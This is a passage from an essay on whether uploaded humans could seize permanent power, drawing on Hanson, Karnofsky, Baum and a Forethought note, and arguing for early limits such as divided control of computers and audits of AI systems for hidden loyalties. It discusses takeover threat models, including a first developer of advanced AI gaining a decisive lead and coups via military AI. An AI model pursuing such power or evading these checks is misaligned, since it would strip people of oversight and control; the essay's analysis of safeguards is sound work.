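Rivals abroad might limit a ruler who no longer needed anyone at home. Hanson's *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* argues that Karnofsky underestimates the cost of a permanent regime. Uploads would do most of the work in their economy, including building and powering the computers they ran on. A ruler who reset them to an earlier state would be left with workers trained for equipment that no longer existed. Spying on everyone and restricting useful news would also be expensive, so freer societies would tend to overtake the ruler's.

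A commenter, evidently Karnofsky, replied that a ruler could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research, which would make the regime less wasteful. He and Hanson agree more than this argument suggests. Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than any other source of change. Hanson worries about a world government, which would have no competitors, and thinks one is more likely if most uploads live in one or a few big cities.

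Competition could end in other ways. Karnofsky suggests that whoever first developed the most advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology. The major powers might also divide up space and agree not to interfere with one another, or distant settlements might be much easier to defend than to attack.

Even if competition continued, it might not reward restraint. Karnofsky expects it to favour the most ambitious and aggressive digital people, who might come to populate most of the galaxy. Hanson likewise predicted in Extropy that uploads reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a smaller share of the population and its wealth. People with the king of Bhutan's attitude to power might therefore become rarer among the powerful, even if nobody's character changed.

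### What would happen to everyone else

Hanson was fairly optimistic in 1994 about relations between uploads and other people. He compared the fear of an upload revolt to the fear that short people might kill all the tall people tonight. Short people don't do this, he argued, partly because they have tall friends and because the killing might spread to other groups, such as blond people. He recommended letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else, and warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily.

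Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, was more worried. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, he discusses Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, in which some biological humans live on income from their investments while uploads run the economy. Baum thinks the uploads would be so much faster and cleverer than biological humans that they would find a way to take that income. Biological humans would then survive only if the uploads chose to support them. He recommends extreme caution, though he thinks the technology is probably several decades or centuries away.

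Hanson's comparison works best while uploads are divided into many groups that need one another and other people. A short man who killed his tall neighbours would suffer the consequences, but an upload with loyal machines and no rivals might not. Baum's fear is more relevant to an upload in that position. But Baum is describing what uploads would be able to do, and people do not always take everything they can. Parents, for example, have great power over small children, and most of them use it reasonably well.

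### Who would end up with the power

The average person's character may not matter much, because the average person is unlikely to take over a country. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, argues that anyone willing to seize power for themselves would probably be worse than average. Such people are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous, traits that psychologists call the dark triad. Most past rulers also competed for their positions, but an upload who had to defeat every rival on Earth would have won a much harsher contest.

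The same note includes the best argument for optimism. People often behave badly because they have something to gain, and a ruler with secure power and almost unlimited wealth would have less to gain. Many past tyrants forced heavy taxes and labour on their subjects, or killed people they suspected of plotting. An upload with machines that obeyed it would not need anyone's labour and would have fewer plots to fear. It could make everyone else rich at little cost to itself.

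This is a better reason to expect a ruler to be kind than to expect him to give up power. A kind ruler may keep power for ever because he trusts himself more than any successor. Even the volunteers in Zurich, who had nothing to fear, often kept control. Washington's pursuit of Ona Judge also shows that wealth and security do not remove every reason for harshness.

Pessimists can add that ordinary people have consciences and still need courts, police and locks, and that an upload would be the same sort of person with fewer of these restraints. They can also point out that dictators hardly ever retire. But that is partly because dictators fear being punished once they leave office, and the Roman dictator Sulla resigned although nobody was forcing him out.

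Both sides can therefore explain away much of the other's evidence. A mistake by the optimists would be more serious, because their plan fails if they are wrong about even one person. If the pessimists are wrong, they have restricted someone who would have behaved well anyway.

### Relying on character or setting limits first

Society could prepare for powerful uploads by choosing carefully whom to upload and trusting them, or by setting limits on what any upload can do before one gains much power. Forethought recommends limits of this kind for AI. It says that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that several independent institutions have access to the most capable systems, and that auditors check those systems for hidden loyalties.

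Similar rules for uploads might limit how many copies one person could run, or give all the copies a single vote between them. Different organisations could control an upload's computers, electricity and backups. In the extended model, these rules keep *d* high. When *d* is 0.2, the ruler stays however many citizens protest, but raising it to 0.6 makes the ruler leave if more than half of them protest.

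Forethought wants people to agree on such rules early, before they know what position they will end up in, a condition philosophers call a veil of ignorance. A politician who might become either a dictator or a dictator's prisoner has good reason to support strong limits, but he loses much of that reason once he knows he will win. Early limits may also keep leaders from being tempted, since they might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, just as presidents seem to consider evading term limits only when they see one.

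Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many limits on their power on the way to taking over. Presidential term limits have often failed, and those that survived a challenge usually had defenders the president didn't control. A limit on an uploaded human would probably be worthless if only the upload's own copies could enforce it.

Someone has to enforce every limit on power, and the enforcers need good character too. Strict limits could also keep out the best person in an emergency, which was Washington's objection to barring presidents from re-election. These are fair arguments for relying on character, but they don't justify giving one person unlimited power. An enforcer who controls only the electricity supply can do less damage than a ruler who controls everything, and the other enforcers can stop him.

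Choosing an upload carefully and limiting its power work better together than either does alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a carefully chosen upload has a 90% chance of giving up power, and that limits would restrain four out of five of those that refused. Adding the limits would then cut the chance of an unrestrained ruler from 10% to 2%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the uploads that refused to give up power would also work hardest to remove the limits.

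The best time to limit an upload's power would be at the start, while it still depended on other people to keep its computer running. Rome's early dictators similarly took office under customs that others had established and could defend, but the law that made Sulla dictator let him decide when his work was finished.

Karnofsky warns in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that using software to make a society's rules permanent too hastily could leave a huge population living badly for a very long time. A permanent ban on one person controlling all the computers carries much less of that risk than permanent rules about how everyone should live, because later generations could still change almost everything else.
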